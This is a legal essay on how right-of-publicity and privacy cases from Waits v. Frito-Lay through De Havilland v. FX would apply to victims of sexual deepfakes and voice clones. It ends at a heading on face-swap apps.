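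He accepted that the injury may be largely economic, but said *Motschenbacher* had recognised that taking a celebrity's identity can also cause "humiliation, embarrassment, and mental distress". He said courts should look at the nature of the use and how it embarrassed the plaintiff. Waits testified that "this corn chip sermon" had shocked and angered him, and that he spent days phoning friends to say he was not the singer. The jury could also infer that the commercial had humiliated him by making him look like a hypocrite.

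Boochever cited *Grant v. Esquire, Inc.*, a dispute over a photograph, as an example. In 1946 the actor Cary Grant posed for *Esquire* in one of his own suits. In 1971 the magazine reprinted the picture with everything below the collar replaced by a model's body in a $22.50 cardigan. Grant sued, although he did not want anyone, himself included, to profit from his fame. Judge Knapp (1973) held that he could still sue, just as a landowner who leaves his land idle can sue trespassers. Knapp compared Grant with the fashion model Twiggy, who sold her image freely, and wrote that no magazine could crop her head from a posed photograph and put it on another model's torso without her consent. If Grant won at trial, he could recover for any "lacerations to his feelings" he could prove.

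*Grant* is weaker support than Boochever made it seem. Knapp ruled before trial, so Grant had not yet won anything, and Knapp considered the market value of Grant's face more important than Grant's feelings. He would have allowed punitive damages only if *Esquire* had secretly turned the article into an advertisement. He also applied New York law, and relied partly on a common-law right of publicity that New York does not have.

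California's own cases gave Waits firmer support. In *Fairfield v. American Photocopy Equipment Co.* (1955), a case about the use of a lawyer's name in photocopier advertisements, a state appeals court described the injury as "mental and subjective". It held that a plaintiff could recover substantial damages for mental anguish alone, whatever the effect on his business. In *Clark v. Celeb Pub., Inc* (1981), Judge Motley applied that rule to Lynda Clark, a model whose photographs a pornographic magazine had printed on its cover and in its advertisements without her consent. Motley awarded Clark $25,000 for mental anguish, $13,750 for unpaid fees and lost work, and $25,000 in punitive damages because the publisher had continued after her lawyer objected. The publisher never defended the suit, so nobody challenged her evidence.

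Boochever cited *Clark* when he upheld the $75,000 for goodwill. The companies had argued that only a defamation plaintiff can recover for injury to reputation. He replied that California law compensates for all the harm a tort causes. Waits's expert had testified that the commercial would cut the singer's fee by $50,000 to $150,000 if he ever agreed to advertise something.

The jury awarded punitive damages of $1.5 million against Tracy-Locke and $500,000 against Frito-Lay. California allows such damages for malice, which includes "despicable conduct" in conscious disregard of another person's rights. The companies argued that *Midler* was too recent and too vague for them to have known what it prohibited. But agency staff knew about the three-month-old ruling and had warned Frito-Lay of the risk. Boochever called the decision to go ahead "a calculated risk". The lawyer's opinion did not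 help the companies either, because Grossman had left out the most important fact.

Some critics called the award excessive, because Waits might have earned only about $100,000 for singing the commercial himself. Buckley defended it, arguing that punitive damages should reflect the defendant's conduct and wealth rather than the plaintiff's fame. He also described it as the first punitive award in a right of publicity case. That overlooks *Clark*, although Motley had treated the wrong in that case as an invasion of privacy by appropriation.

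A more recent California verdict awarded more for emotional distress. The vitamin retailer GNC admitted liability for using pictures of a model, Jason Olive, after its permission had expired. The jury awarded him $1,123,000, of which $910,000 was for emotional distress. Rothman (2018), in *Emotional Distress Award Affirmed for Model in California*, stresses that he had agreed to the original photographs and to their use in the same campaign. He was not a well-known celebrity, but he had earned as much as $25,000 a day at the height of his career, so the case is a poor guide to what someone with no career in front of a camera could recover. The jury gave him no punitive damages, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Olive v. General Nutrition Centers, Inc* (2019). He had sought more than $20 million on top of his actual damages, and the courts decided that neither side had won, so he did not recover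 his legal fees under section 3344 either.

### What Waits offers the victim of a deepfake

*Midler* and *Waits* give good grounds for saying that a man who posts a sexual deepfake of a woman he knows has taken something from her, even though the body in the image is not hers and she never did what it shows. Neither singer performed in the commercials, but both had a claim because the defendants had copied something by which people recognised them. The woman's face would support a claim as well as a voice, and might support a stronger one, because Noonan read "likeness" in section 3344 as a visual image. A fabricated picture could therefore fall within the statute even though Hedwig's singing did not, but an AI clone of her voice might run into the same difficulty as Midler's statutory claim.

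She could bring the claim even if she had never sold her image and never would. Waits and Grant had both refused to trade on their fame, and Waits's refusal increased his damages because it explained why the commercial humiliated him. If the man kept posting the image after she told him to stop, he would be acting much like Clark's publisher, and she could ask for punitive damages.

Unlike Waits, who was humiliated because people thought he had sold out, she might be humiliated even if every viewer knew the image was fake. Boochever's emphasis on the nature of the use would allow damages for that distress, as long as she could establish liability without showing that anyone had thought the image was real.

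A bigger obstacle is that Midler and Waits both sued over advertisements, and the man is not selling anything. This difference mattered in *Hoffman v. Capital Cities*, a later case in which Boochever ruled on an altered photograph. In 1997 *Los Angeles* magazine took a still from the film *Tootsie*, kept Dustin Hoffman's head, and replaced his body with that of a male model in a silk evening dress and high heels, according to the opinion. A trial judge awarded Hoffman $3 million, half of it punitive, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (1999) reported. The Ninth Circuit overturned the whole award in 2001. Boochever held that the picture was not commercial speech because it appeared in an article rather than an advertisement, so the First Amendment protected it fully, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001).

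As a public figure, Hoffman could then win only by proving "actual malice", the same knowing or reckless falsehood that *Hill* required. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press in *Court protects magazine's spoof photo spread* (2001), he failed partly because the magazine had told readers that it had altered the pictures. *Esquire* had also told its readers that it had altered Grant's picture, in almost the same way, yet Knapp was ready to let a jury decide whether it owed Grant money. In California the appeals court's ruling in *Hoffman* carries more weight than a New York trial judge's. The ruling would help a man who labelled his deepfake of an actress as fake, but it would be less helpful to someone who passed the image off as real, or whose target was a private person to whom the actual malice rule might not apply.

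Fame matters less when a woman sues over her face than when she sues over her voice. The requirement that the voice be widely known comes from Noonan's rule in *Midler* about professional singers, and California has let models who are not celebrities sue over their pictures. But if the man had cloned her voice, she would have to persuade a court to extend *Midler* beyond singers. A false endorsement claim would be harder still, since she probably has no commercial interest in her identity.

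### White v. Samsung and the objection that the right had grown too broad

A week before *Waits*, another Ninth Circuit panel extended the right of publicity to an advertisement featuring a robot that nobody could have mistaken for the plaintiff, Vanna White, hostess of the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. Samsung's humorous magazine campaign suggested that its products would still be in use in the next century. This advertisement showed the robot in a blond wig, gown and jewellery beside the show's letter board, with a caption describing it as the longest-running game show in 2012. White had not agreed to the advertisement, which Samsung and its agency called the "Vanna White" ad. They had paid other celebrities who appeared in the campaign.

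In *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.* (1992), Judge Goodwin held that the robot was not White's "likeness" under section 3344 because it had mechanical features, unlike a mannequin moulded to her exact features. But he let her common-law claim go to a jury because it depended on whether Samsung had taken her identity, not on how it had done so. If the law listed nine forbidden methods, he wrote, it would only challenge a clever advertiser "to come up with the tenth". The wig, the gown and the board did not identify anyone individually, but together they left little doubt about whom the robot represented.

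Judge Alarcon dissented from that part of the ruling. He wrote that no California court had ever found a violation without the use of a name or likeness, and that when the legislature expanded section 3344 in 1984, it added voice and signature but not identity in general. He thought the majority had confused White with her role, since any blond hostess on that set would remind viewers of her. He distinguished *Motschenbacher* and *Midler*, where the advertisements had given the impression that the plaintiffs were taking part, because nobody could mistake the robot for White.

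The full court declined to rehear *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.*, and three judges dissented. Judge Kozinski (1993) wrote for them that the panel had made it unlawful for advertisers "to remind the public of a celebrity". He pointed out that nobody would have thought of White without the game board, and that a monkey in a wig beside the board would have evoked her just as well. In his view, the panel had given her an exclusive right in what she did for a living rather than in how she looked. He argued that such protection stifles creativity because new work always builds on older work. Copyright therefore has limits that the new right lacked, including fair use, the freedom to copy ideas, and the right to make soundalike recordings.

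He also saw a conflict with federal law. People may parody a copyrighted television show within the limits of fair use, but they can hardly do so without evoking its actors, who could now each demand payment. And because a Californian's right also applies in other states, an advertiser in Florida might have to pay a local newsreader from Reno, Nevada, whom it had never heard of, if she lived in California. Finally, Kozinski objected that the panel had dismissed the First Amendment too easily. Commercial speech has less protection than other speech, but the U.S. Supreme Court requires judges to ask whether a restriction on it directly serves a substantial state interest and is narrow enough, which the panel had not done.

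Goodwin had answered some of these points in the panel's opinion, in reply to Alarcon. He wrote that the ruling concerned only the use of celebrity to sell products. Such an advertisement works by evoking the celebrity, so Samsung could have avoided the problem by using a generic hostess, though the joke would have been weaker. Other forms of expression, such as parody, would usually be safe because "the first amendment hurdle will bar most right of publicity actions" against them. This reply is reasonable for advertisers, but it does not explain why the panel skipped the usual test for restrictions on commercial speech.

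Kozinski's complaint about reminders applies less well to *Waits*, because the jury there had to find that listeners believed they were hearing Waits himself. It also applies poorly to a realistic sexual deepfake, which reproduces the woman's own face, so she would not need the broad idea of identity that Kozinski attacked. Even he accepted that California gave White an exclusive right to use her likeness commercially. Alarcon's narrower reading would also cover the woman in the deepfake, because the image presents her as the person in it.

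The parody argument is harder for a woman depicted in a deepfake to answer, particularly if she is a public figure and the man who posted it says he was mocking her. Kozinski doubted that even a right limited to names and likenesses could survive without an exception for parody. Goodwin saw no need for one in an advertisement, but in defending his ruling he conceded that most claims against other kinds of expression would fail. A man who posted a deepfake without selling anything could cite that concession in his defence.

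## Sexual images in publicity cases before AI

Despite Goodwin's concession, a person may still have a claim over a picture that appears outside an advertisement. In three cases between 1978 and 2009, people depicted in sexual images, or their relatives, won rulings against companies that had published the images or were about to. The earliest case concerned a nude drawing of the boxer Muhammad Ali, which is the closest of the three to a deepfake because an artist had invented the scene.

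### Ali v. Playgirl

The February 1978 issue of *Playgirl* included a drawing of a nude black man sitting in the corner of a boxing ring, with his taped hands resting on the ropes. The caption was "Mystery Man", but an accompanying verse called him "the Greatest", Muhammad Ali's nickname. Ali, who had not consented, sued under section 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which covers the use of someone's picture for advertising or trade, and under a common-law right of publicity. In *Ali v. Playgirl, Inc.* (1978), Judge Gagliardi granted him a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the court decides the case.

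Gagliardi read "portrait or picture" in section 51 to include any representation in which people can recognise the plaintiff. He recognised Ali's cheekbones, nose, eyes, smile and hair. The boxing ring was another clue, and Ali had called himself "the Greatest" so often that Gagliardi needed no evidence that the verse was about Ali. Playgirl's lawyer nearly conceded that the picture showed him.

Gagliardi's reasoning did not depend on whether any reader thought Ali had posed. In *Waits*, Boochever left open whether people must believe they are hearing or seeing the real person. Under Gagliardi's approach, a woman in a sexual deepfake would only have to be recognisable, so a label calling the image fake would not defeat her claim. But his was only a preliminary ruling by one trial judge.

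The drawing was part of the magazine's contents, not an advertisement, so Ali had to show that Playgirl had used it for trade. New York courts do not count a use as trade if it accompanies news. Gagliardi found that an invented picture beside a "plainly fictional" verse was not news. Applying a test from *Grant v. Esquire*, he concluded that the magazine had printed the drawing merely to attract attention. Playgirl also argued that the statute did not protect an athlete who sought publicity so "stridently". Gagliardi answered that fame may make a person's activities newsworthy, but does not let others exploit the person's image for profit.

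A woman in a deepfake could argue that her picture also conveys no facts. But the same could be said of many cartoons, and Gagliardi did not have to explain how his reasoning would apply to satire, because nobody argued that holding Playgirl liable would be unconstitutional. A publisher today would make that argument and cite the Ninth Circuit's ruling for the magazine in *Hoffman*. Ali's common-law claim, for which Gagliardi relied on *Haelan*, would fail in New York today.

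Gagliardi granted the injunction because he thought money would be an inadequate remedy. Ali's likeness had commercial value, much like a company's goodwill, and it would be very hard to prove how much of that value Playgirl had taken. Gagliardi also reasoned that a full frontal nude drawing might damage Ali's marketable reputation in a way that an ordinary sketch would not, but he did not mention humiliation in this part of the opinion.

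Newsstand sales were due to end within days of the first hearing, but Playgirl planned to sell the issue in England. It argued that a New York court could not stop those sales, citing Howard Hughes's suit over a board game about his career. An appeals court had limited Hughes's injunction to New York because the law might differ elsewhere. Gagliardi thought this concern mattered less when only one foreign country was involved, and he extended the order to England. He also told Playgirl to keep its remaining copies and the printing plates in New York. This solution would be much harder to apply to an image on the internet, which may reach every country at once.

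### Michaels v. Internet Entertainment Group

In 1994 the actor Pamela Anderson Lee and Bret Michaels, the singer of the rock band Poison, recorded themselves having sex. Three years later Internet Entertainment Group (IEG), which ran a subscription website for sexual material, obtained a copy and announced plans to publish it. Michaels sued, and Lee joined the case. Judge Pregerson (1998) granted a preliminary injunction in *Michaels v. Internet Entertainment Group, Inc* on three separate grounds: copyright, the right of publicity and privacy.

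The copyright claim was the simplest. IEG did not dispute that the couple owned the copyright in the tape, but said it had bought a licence through a private investigator. It had paid him $16,500 and promised another $15,000 if it distributed the tape for two weeks. The investigator testified that he had sold only the physical tape. He had earlier offered Michaels $1 million for the rights, but Michaels's agent refused. Pregerson would not infer a deal that "defies economic rationality". He also rejected IEG's request to show short clips as fair use, because such websites sold short clips and still images.

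The copyright claim could stop IEG from distributing any part of the tape because Michaels and Lee had made the recording themselves. Such a claim would rarely help a deepfake victim, because someone else created the scene her face appears in.

IEG argued that the Copyright Act overrode the publicity claim. Pregerson agreed that the Act would override a claim about copying the tape alone, but the couple also complained that IEG had advertised it on radio, television and the internet using their names and descriptions of their bodies. IEG had about 100,000 subscribers who each paid $14.95 a month, and its president estimated that up to a third would cancel if it failed to deliver the tape. The couple had lost the chance to profit from their identities, and they presented evidence that the association with pornography had harmed their careers in mainstream entertainment.

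Because the publicity claim was about advertising, it supported only a limited order. Pregerson prohibited IEG from using the couple's names and likenesses to sell the tape, but not from discussing them or the lawsuit. He cited *Zacchini* for the point that damages pose little risk to free expression, and said the risk is greatest with a prior restraint, an order that stops speech in advance. *Zacchini* had left open whether a plaintiff could get an injunction under the right of publicity, and Pregerson concluded that one could, at least against commercial speech. A similar order could stop a website from using an actress's name to sell a deepfake of her, but would not necessarily require a site that gave the deepfake away to remove it.

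The privacy claim, which rested mainly on public disclosure of private facts, supported a ban on distributing the tape itself. IEG argued that Lee had no privacy left in sexual matters because she was a "sex symbol" who had appeared nude in films and magazines, and a tape of her with her husband, Tommy Lee, was already in circulation. Pregerson replied that playing sexual roles does not open an actor's real sex life to the public, and that the exposure of one sexual encounter does not end her privacy in all the others.

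He then considered newsworthiness by weighing the social value of the material, the depth of the intrusion and how far the couple had sought fame. Only the last of these favoured IEG. He found it "difficult if not impossible" to name any social value in distributing the tape. He added that money could not make the acts private again and that subscribers could copy the tape as soon as IEG posted it.

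Pregerson's description of this injury applies well to a sexual deepfake, which people can copy just as quickly. The tort of public disclosure of private facts fits less well, because a fabricated image discloses no fact about the woman's sex life. False light is the more natural privacy claim, at least if the maker did not label the image as fake.

Other attempts to block sexual images failed after the injunction. In November of the same year, Pregerson lifted a restraining order that had kept IEG from circulating 12 nude photographs of the radio host Laura Schlessinger, taken two decades earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Celebrities Lose Nude Photo Cases*. On the same day, Lee lost a bid to block the tape of her and Tommy Lee.

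### When a sexual image counts as news

In September 1998, less than five months after the injunction, the same court ruled that a television news report could include brief excerpts from the Michaels tape. In *Gawker Media, LLC v. Bollea*, Judge Black (2014) summarised the decision as finding that the dispute over the tape was a matter of legitimate public interest and that the images were "clearly part of the story". IEG had also wanted to show short clips, but clips were its product, whereas the programme used them to illustrate a report.

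Black relied on this distinction when a Florida appeals court reversed an injunction that the wrestler Hulk Hogan (Terry Bollea) had won against the website Gawker. Gawker had published a report on Hogan's extramarital affair and included less than two minutes of excerpts from a 30-minute sex tape. Hogan's claims included the right of publicity. Black held that the injunction was an unconstitutional prior restraint because Hogan had discussed the affair in public and the excerpts were connected with that discussion. Black accepted that Gawker would probably profit from the extra visitors, but thought this was different from selling the tape. The ruling did not decide whether Gawker owed Hogan damages.

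Black also noted that Gawker had not made the recording, and that Hogan did not allege that Gawker had obtained it unlawfully. Someone who creates a deepfake could not use this reasoning, but a news outlet reporting on a deepfake scandal might, and could add that the image was part of the story. The objection is that the outlet could describe the image without showing it. Pregerson made a similar point against IEG when he doubted that anyone needed to see the Michaels tape to discuss it.

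Some courts have required only that the pictures accompany a newsworthy article. In 1997 another federal judge in Los Angeles dismissed a suit by Pamela Anderson Lee and Tommy Lee over intimate photographs in *Penthouse*. He reasoned that the pictures accompanied a "newsworthy" article about their lives, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Celebrity couple lose fight over publication of photos* (1997). MTV's *Pamela Anderson, Tommy Lee Lawsuit Thrown Out* reported that he also dismissed a claim over her picture on the cover. If that approach were generally correct, a magazine could protect almost any sexual picture of a celebrity by printing a short profile beside it.

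A false presentation can defeat the newsworthiness defence, however. In *Solano v. Playgirl*, a man sued over the magazine's use of his photograph, and a federal appeals court held that a jury could find that the editors had knowingly or recklessly published a misleading cover. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2002) reported that the defence does not apply once a plaintiff proves such actual malice. That would help a public figure sue someone who passed off a deepfake as a real recording.

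### Toffoloni v. LFP Publishing

The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Georgia, examined the link between article and pictures more closely in a case about Nancy Benoit, a model and professional wrestler. Her husband, the wrestler Chris Benoit, murdered her and their son in June 2007 and then killed himself. About twenty years earlier, Nancy had posed nude for a photographer. Her mother, Maureen Toffoloni, said that Nancy asked him immediately afterwards to destroy the pictures and believed that he had. He had kept a video, and *Hustler* printed stills from it in its March 2008 issue. Toffoloni sued for violation of her daughter's right of publicity, which in Georgia passes to a person's heirs.

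The trial judge dismissed the suit because Benoit's death was a matter of public interest. In *Toffoloni v. LFP Publishing Group, LLC* (2009), Judge Wilson reversed. He accepted that an article about Benoit's life was newsworthy, but held that the article did not make the photographs newsworthy.

Wilson first compared the article with the pictures. The cover and the table of contents advertised nude photographs and did not mention an article. The text filled about a third of one page, beside two photographs, and the next page consisted of eight more photographs. He concluded that "the article was incidental to the photographs". He cited a Georgia case in which the seller of plastic busts of Martin Luther King Jr. had included a free biographical booklet, which made no difference to the claim by King's estate.

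Wilson then found no connection between the photographs and the murder, in either subject or time. The trial judge had relied on an older Georgia case in which a newspaper lawfully printed pictures of a murdered child's body. Wilson pointed out that those pictures showed the event the newspaper was reporting. He reasoned that little would remain of the right of publicity if an infamous murder made every image of the victim newsworthy.

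This test would usually favour the victim of a sexual deepfake. A fabricated picture of a politician having sex gives readers no information about her divorce, even though the divorce itself may be news. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press wrote in *LFP Publishing v. Toffoloni* that the decision "strictly defined" newsworthiness, and urged the U.S. Supreme Court to review it. The Court declined, as Courthouse News Service reported.

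To explain the economic side of the claim, Wilson followed *Douglass v. Hustler Magazine*, a 1985 Seventh Circuit case. The actress Robyn Douglass had posed nude for *Playboy*, and *Hustler* printed unpublished photographs of her without her permission. The court held that she was entitled to control where, when and how often she appeared, so agreeing to one publication had not given *Hustler* permission for another. Adult performers could make the same argument against deepfakes.

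Benoit, unlike Douglass, had apparently never wanted anyone to publish nude pictures of her, and Wilson thought this strengthened her claim to protection. He held that her mother could control the images in order "to maximize the economic benefit" of her daughter's posthumous fame, though he admitted that this economic reasoning might seem crude. It fits Benoit's injury poorly, because she had asked for the pictures to be destroyed.

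In 2011 a jury awarded Toffoloni $125,000 in compensation and $19,603,600 in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $250,000, the most that Georgia normally allows unless the defendant specifically intended to cause harm. Both sides appealed. In *Toffoloni v. LFP Publishing Group, LLC* (2012), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit removed the punitive award but left the $125,000 in place.

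The appeals court found overwhelming evidence that the magazine's staff had honestly believed the photographs were newsworthy. The staff had consulted the company's lawyers at least three times, and the lawyers had approved publication each time. The trial judge had initially made the same mistake, and the appeals court did not think that publishers should have to know the law better than he did. The advertising agency in *Waits* had no such excuse, because it had not given its lawyer the full facts.

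Someone who makes a deepfake to humiliate a former partner could hardly claim that he thought he was reporting news. If she proved that he specifically intended to harm her, Georgia's $250,000 limit would not apply either. But she would first have to prove that he violated her right of publicity.

### If nobody sells the image

Ali, Michaels, Lee and Benoit were all known to the public, and in each case a company used the images to sell magazines or subscriptions. None of the three rulings decided whether a man violates the right of publicity by sending a fabricated sexual image of a colleague to others in the office for free.

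Section 51 probably does not cover him. The Georgia definition that Wilson quoted requires a use for the "financial gain of the appropriator". California's common law might cover him, but Pregerson did not have to decide whether any other kind of advantage counts, because IEG's was plainly commercial. A website that shows deepfakes for free but earns money from advertising falls in between. Its owner could quote Black's distinction between selling a tape and profiting indirectly from visitors. The victim could reply that Gagliardi found a use for trade when a magazine printed a picture merely to attract attention.

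The colleague's claim could still succeed even though she is not well known, but she would have more to prove than Ali did, because a judge could recognise him without help and she might need friends or co-workers to testify that they had recognised her.

A woman with no public career would also need a different argument for an injunction. Gagliardi thought money was an inadequate remedy because the commercial value of Ali's likeness was hard to measure, and Pregerson cited him in ruling on the publicity claim. The woman could rely instead on Pregerson's privacy reasoning, since people can copy her image as easily as a celebrity's and money cannot undo the exposure. But a court would have to apply that reasoning to her publicity claim, or she would have to bring a privacy claim as well.

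A woman who did not know who had made a sexual image of her might have nobody to sue. Ali could stop distribution of the drawing by suing the magazine's publisher, and he did not seek an injunction against the man accused of drawing it. In *Michaels*, the private investigator refused to name the client who had supplied the tape, but Judge Pregerson could still order IEG not to distribute it. His injunction bound only IEG and those acting with it. About ten days before he issued it, a website in the Netherlands had posted 148 seconds of the tape.

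## Game avatars, face swaps and voice clones in court

Playgirl never argued that the First Amendment protected its drawing of Ali. A California defendant who makes that argument today usually relies on the transformative use test, which protects a work that adds enough new expression to a person's likeness. The California Supreme Court created the test in 2001 in a case about a drawing on a T-shirt. Judges have since applied it in cases about football players in video games, a television drama and a face-swapping app, none of which involved a sexual deepfake.

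### The Three Stooges and the Autumn brothers

Gary Saderup had drawn celebrities in charcoal for more than 25 years. He made $75,000 in profit selling lithographs and T-shirts of his drawing of the Three Stooges, a slapstick trio. Comedy III Productions owned the Stooges' publicity rights under a California statute that closely resembles section 3344 but covers deceased celebrities. The company sued Saderup and won his profits plus $150,000 in legal fees.

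In *Comedy III Productions, Inc. v. Gary Saderup, Inc.* (2001), a unanimous California Supreme Court upheld the award in an opinion by Justice Mosk. Saderup had argued that the statute covered only advertising. Mosk replied that the legislature had deliberately extended liability to uses "on or in" products, and that a T-shirt is a product. The free speech question was harder because the drawing did not advertise anything, so Mosk could not rely on the weaker protection that commercial speech receives, as judges can in cases like *Midler* and *Waits*.

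Mosk wrote that people use celebrities to debate culture and values, and that a broad right of publicity could let a star suppress unflattering commentary that she could not stop by suing for defamation. An artist does not lose First Amendment protection by selling the work or printing it on a T-shirt. He therefore called the right of publicity "essentially an economic right" that gives nobody the power to censor. But the Stooges had spent decades creating their characters, and a state may let performers and their heirs profit from such work. He cited *Zacchini* for this, though he acknowledged that the case was unusual because it involved copying an entire act.

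To balance the two interests, Mosk borrowed from copyright law the idea of a "transformative" work, one that adds new expression, meaning or message to what it copies. Under his test, a court asks whether the celebrity's likeness is one of the "raw materials" of an original work or its "very sum and substance". The work must be primarily the defendant's own expression "of something other than the likeness of the celebrity". Judges should compare how much of the work is imitation and how much is creation, without rating its quality, so vulgar work can qualify. In a close case, they can also ask whether the work's economic value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame. The celebrity generally has no claim if it doesn't, but the work may still be transformative even if it does.

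Mosk reasoned that a parody or distortion is a poor substitute for an ordinary picture, so it rarely takes sales from the celebrity. Saderup had used his skill to make "literal, conventional depictions", which compete directly with licensed merchandise. Saderup objected that the court was protecting mockery while punishing respectful portraits. Mosk answered that he preferred neither kind of picture and was concerned with who should profit from conventional ones.

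Mosk thought that Andy Warhol's silkscreens of Marilyn Monroe and Elvis Presley might well pass the test, because Warhol used distortion and context to comment on celebrity itself. It is hard to see how a judge could distinguish Warhol's work from Saderup's without forming some view of their merits as artists. Mosk conceded that the distinction would "sometimes be subtle".

The California Supreme Court found its next such case, *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003), easy to decide. The rock musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter sued over a comic book with two villains called Johnny and Edgar Autumn. The villains had the brothers' long white hair and albino features, and one wore a tall hat like Johnny's, but they were half human and half worm. The court held that the Winters were only raw material for a larger and quite expressive story, and that the drawings would not satisfy fans who wanted a picture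 of the brothers. Because the comic was transformative, the court considered it irrelevant whether the publisher had used the brothers' fame to sell it. The court added that judges can often decide such cases early, by comparing the work with a picture of the plaintiff, and that doing so protects speech because long litigation discourages it.

The Winters had also complained that the comic showed them as depraved creatures who committed murder and bestiality. This did not help them because, under Mosk's test, a degrading change to someone's likeness counts as new expression just as a flattering one does.

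### Football players in a video game

California's intermediate appeals courts applied the test to two video games, with opposite results. In *Kirby v. Sega* (2006), the singer Kierin Kirby lost her claim over Ulala, a dancing reporter from the 25th century who used some of her catchphrases but had a different build and dance moves. In *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011), the court sided with the band No Doubt. The band had licensed its likeness for *Band Hero*, a game in which users perform as rock stars, but alleged that Activision had exceeded the licence by letting users make the band's avatars play any song in the game. The court held that the avatars were exact depictions of the musicians doing what had made them famous. Users could make the avatars perform in outer space or sing songs the band would have objected to, but this did not change the result.

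Two federal appeals courts later drew on *No Doubt* in suits by two former college quarterbacks against Electronic Arts (EA) over its *NCAA Football* games. Samuel Keller had played for Arizona State and then Nebraska. The quarterback on each virtual team matched him in height, weight, skin tone, hair, home state, playing style and helmet visor. EA sent detailed questionnaires to the teams' equipment managers to get these details right. It left players' names off the jerseys, but users could upload the names themselves. Ryan Hart, who had played for Rutgers, brought a nearly identical suit under New Jersey law. Both men won on appeal in 2013, each by two votes to one.

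The Third Circuit decided *Hart v. EA* first, in 2013. The majority adopted California's test and looked for anything that transformed Hart's identity. It found that the avatar itself did not, reasoning that recreating a person in a new medium cannot be enough, because Saderup's charcoal drawing would then have passed. The setting did not transform his identity either, because the avatar played college football in a college stadium, as Hart had.

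EA also pointed out that users could alter the avatars. The majority replied that small changes leave the player recognisable, while after a large change his likeness "simply ceases to be" and the game no longer uses it. It also shared the Screen Actors Guild's concern that a company could copy anyone it liked and then escape liability by adding an editing feature. The Guild's example was a violent shooting game featuring the Pope and the Dalai Lama, in which users could adjust the two men's characteristics. The majority noted in a footnote that such a game might still pass because it contrasts spiritual leaders with extreme violence.

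EA's broadest argument was that the games were transformative as a whole because they contained so much original work, from graphics to invented seasons. The majority counted only creative elements that affected the use or meaning of Hart's identity. Otherwise, a company could use a celebrity's unaltered likeness in one part of a game and avoid liability by filling a larger part with fantasy.

Ten weeks later the Ninth Circuit reached the same result in Keller's case. Judge Bybee (2013), in *In re NCAA Student-Athlete Name & Likeness Licensing Litigation*, found the facts very close to those of *No Doubt*, because EA had recreated Keller "in the very setting in which he has achieved renown". He also rejected EA's argument that it was free to use the players' likenesses because it had built them largely from public information. He wrote that programmers can make a realistic likeness of any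 celebrity from public pictures and videos, and that accepting EA's argument "would neuter the right of publicity in our digital world". He gave the example of a virtual Tom Brady, the football star, appearing in commercials without Brady's consent. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that generates someone's face from photographs on the internet.

Neither ruling made EA liable. Bybee held only that a reasonable jury could find the game not transformative, so EA could not end the case at the outset.

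The dissenting judges thought the majorities had misread Mosk, who had asked about the work as a whole. In Keller's case, Judge Thomas described the game as "interactive historical fiction" with thousands of unnamed players, and said someone could play it endlessly without meeting Keller's avatar. He saw no evidence that Keller's presence sold copies. He also considered athletes' economic right very limited, because college rules barred them from licensing their images. Bybee answered that EA would not have gone to such lengths to imitate each player if the imitation had no value, and that athletes can profit from their college fame after they graduate.

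Judge Ambro, dissenting in Hart's case, relied on a Sixth Circuit decision about a collage commemorating Tiger Woods's victory in the 1997 Masters. The artist had used realistic images of Woods, but the court found the collage transformative because the combination of images conveyed a message about his achievement. Ambro argued that Woods's likeness alone could not explain that result. The Third Circuit majority partly answered him by reasoning that the surrounding images gave Woods's picture a new meaning. For the same reason, it protected a photograph of Hart that appeared briefly in a montage in a later edition of the game.

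Ambro's other objection is harder to answer. He thought the majority was penalising EA for realism. Films and biographies may portray real people accurately and for profit, and the U.S. Supreme Court has held that video games deserve the same protection. In *Keller v. EA*, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2013) relayed a similar criticism from her colleague Tyler Ochoa, who saw the Ninth Circuit treating one medium worse than others.

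Courts elsewhere use different tests. One, taken from *Rogers v. Grimaldi*, a Second Circuit case about a film title, allows the use of a person's identity unless it is wholly unrelated to the work or is a disguised advertisement. The Third Circuit rejected that test because it would never let a football player sue over a football video game. Missouri's Supreme Court asks whether a product predominantly exploits the commercial value of someone's identity. The Third Circuit thought this approach would require judges to act as art critics. The Eighth and Tenth Circuits weigh the celebrity's interest against the public's in each case.

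The choice of test could decide a deepfake case. A deepfake of an actress is related to her, so the *Rogers* test would probably protect it unless it advertised something else. Missouri's test would be much better for her if the maker was selling the image.

### Films about real people

Five years after *Keller*, a California court faced the problem Ambro had raised. The actress Olivia de Havilland had sued the day before her 101st birthday over *Feud: Bette and Joan*, a television drama about the rivalry between Bette Davis and Joan Crawford. Catherine Zeta-Jones played de Havilland for less than 17 of its 392 minutes, partly in an interview the writers had invented. De Havilland had not given permission, and her expert valued the use of her identity at between $1.38 million and $2.1 million. The trial judge let the suit continue, finding nothing transformative about the portrayal because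 FX, the network, had admitted that it wanted the portrayal to be as realistic as possible.

The California Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *De Havilland v. FX Networks, LLC* (2018). It observed that, under the trial judge's reasoning, a film would become more unlawful the more accurately it portrayed people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had also urged the court not to apply the test in a way that punished realism, according to Stanford's centre for internet law (CIS). The court held that the First Amendment lets filmmakers portray real people, whether world-famous or unknown, without buying their consent. Producers often pay for someone's story, but they do so to gain access to the person's memories or to avoid a lawsuit.

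The court also doubted that a television programme is a "product" under section 3344, though it did not have to decide. It thought Mosk's test made sense for T-shirts and other merchandise but noted that judges had "struggled mightily" to apply it to films and plays. *Feud* passed the test anyway, because de Havilland's character took up about 4.2 percent of the series and the series' value came mainly from its writers, director and cast. Tushnet (2018), in *Feud lawsuit foiled, but questions about transformativeness remain*, wondered why sketch artists and game designers do not get the same freedom. The court's distinction between merchandise and stories explains Saderup's case better than Keller's, since a video game can tell a story too.

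Someone who makes a sexual deepfake would have some difficulty using *De Havilland* to defend it as a short film about a real person. Viewers of *Feud* saw Zeta-Jones playing a part, and the judges did not consider a digital replica that viewers could mistake for de Havilland herself. The court also distinguished an older case in which Clint Eastwood sued over a tabloid story about a supposed love triangle. Eastwood said the story was entirely false, and a court let his publicity claim proceed. *Feud*'s creators, by contrast, had not invented an entire article "out of whole cloth" for economic gain. A fabricated sex scene that someone sells looks more like the tabloid story.

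### A face-swap app and two cloned voices

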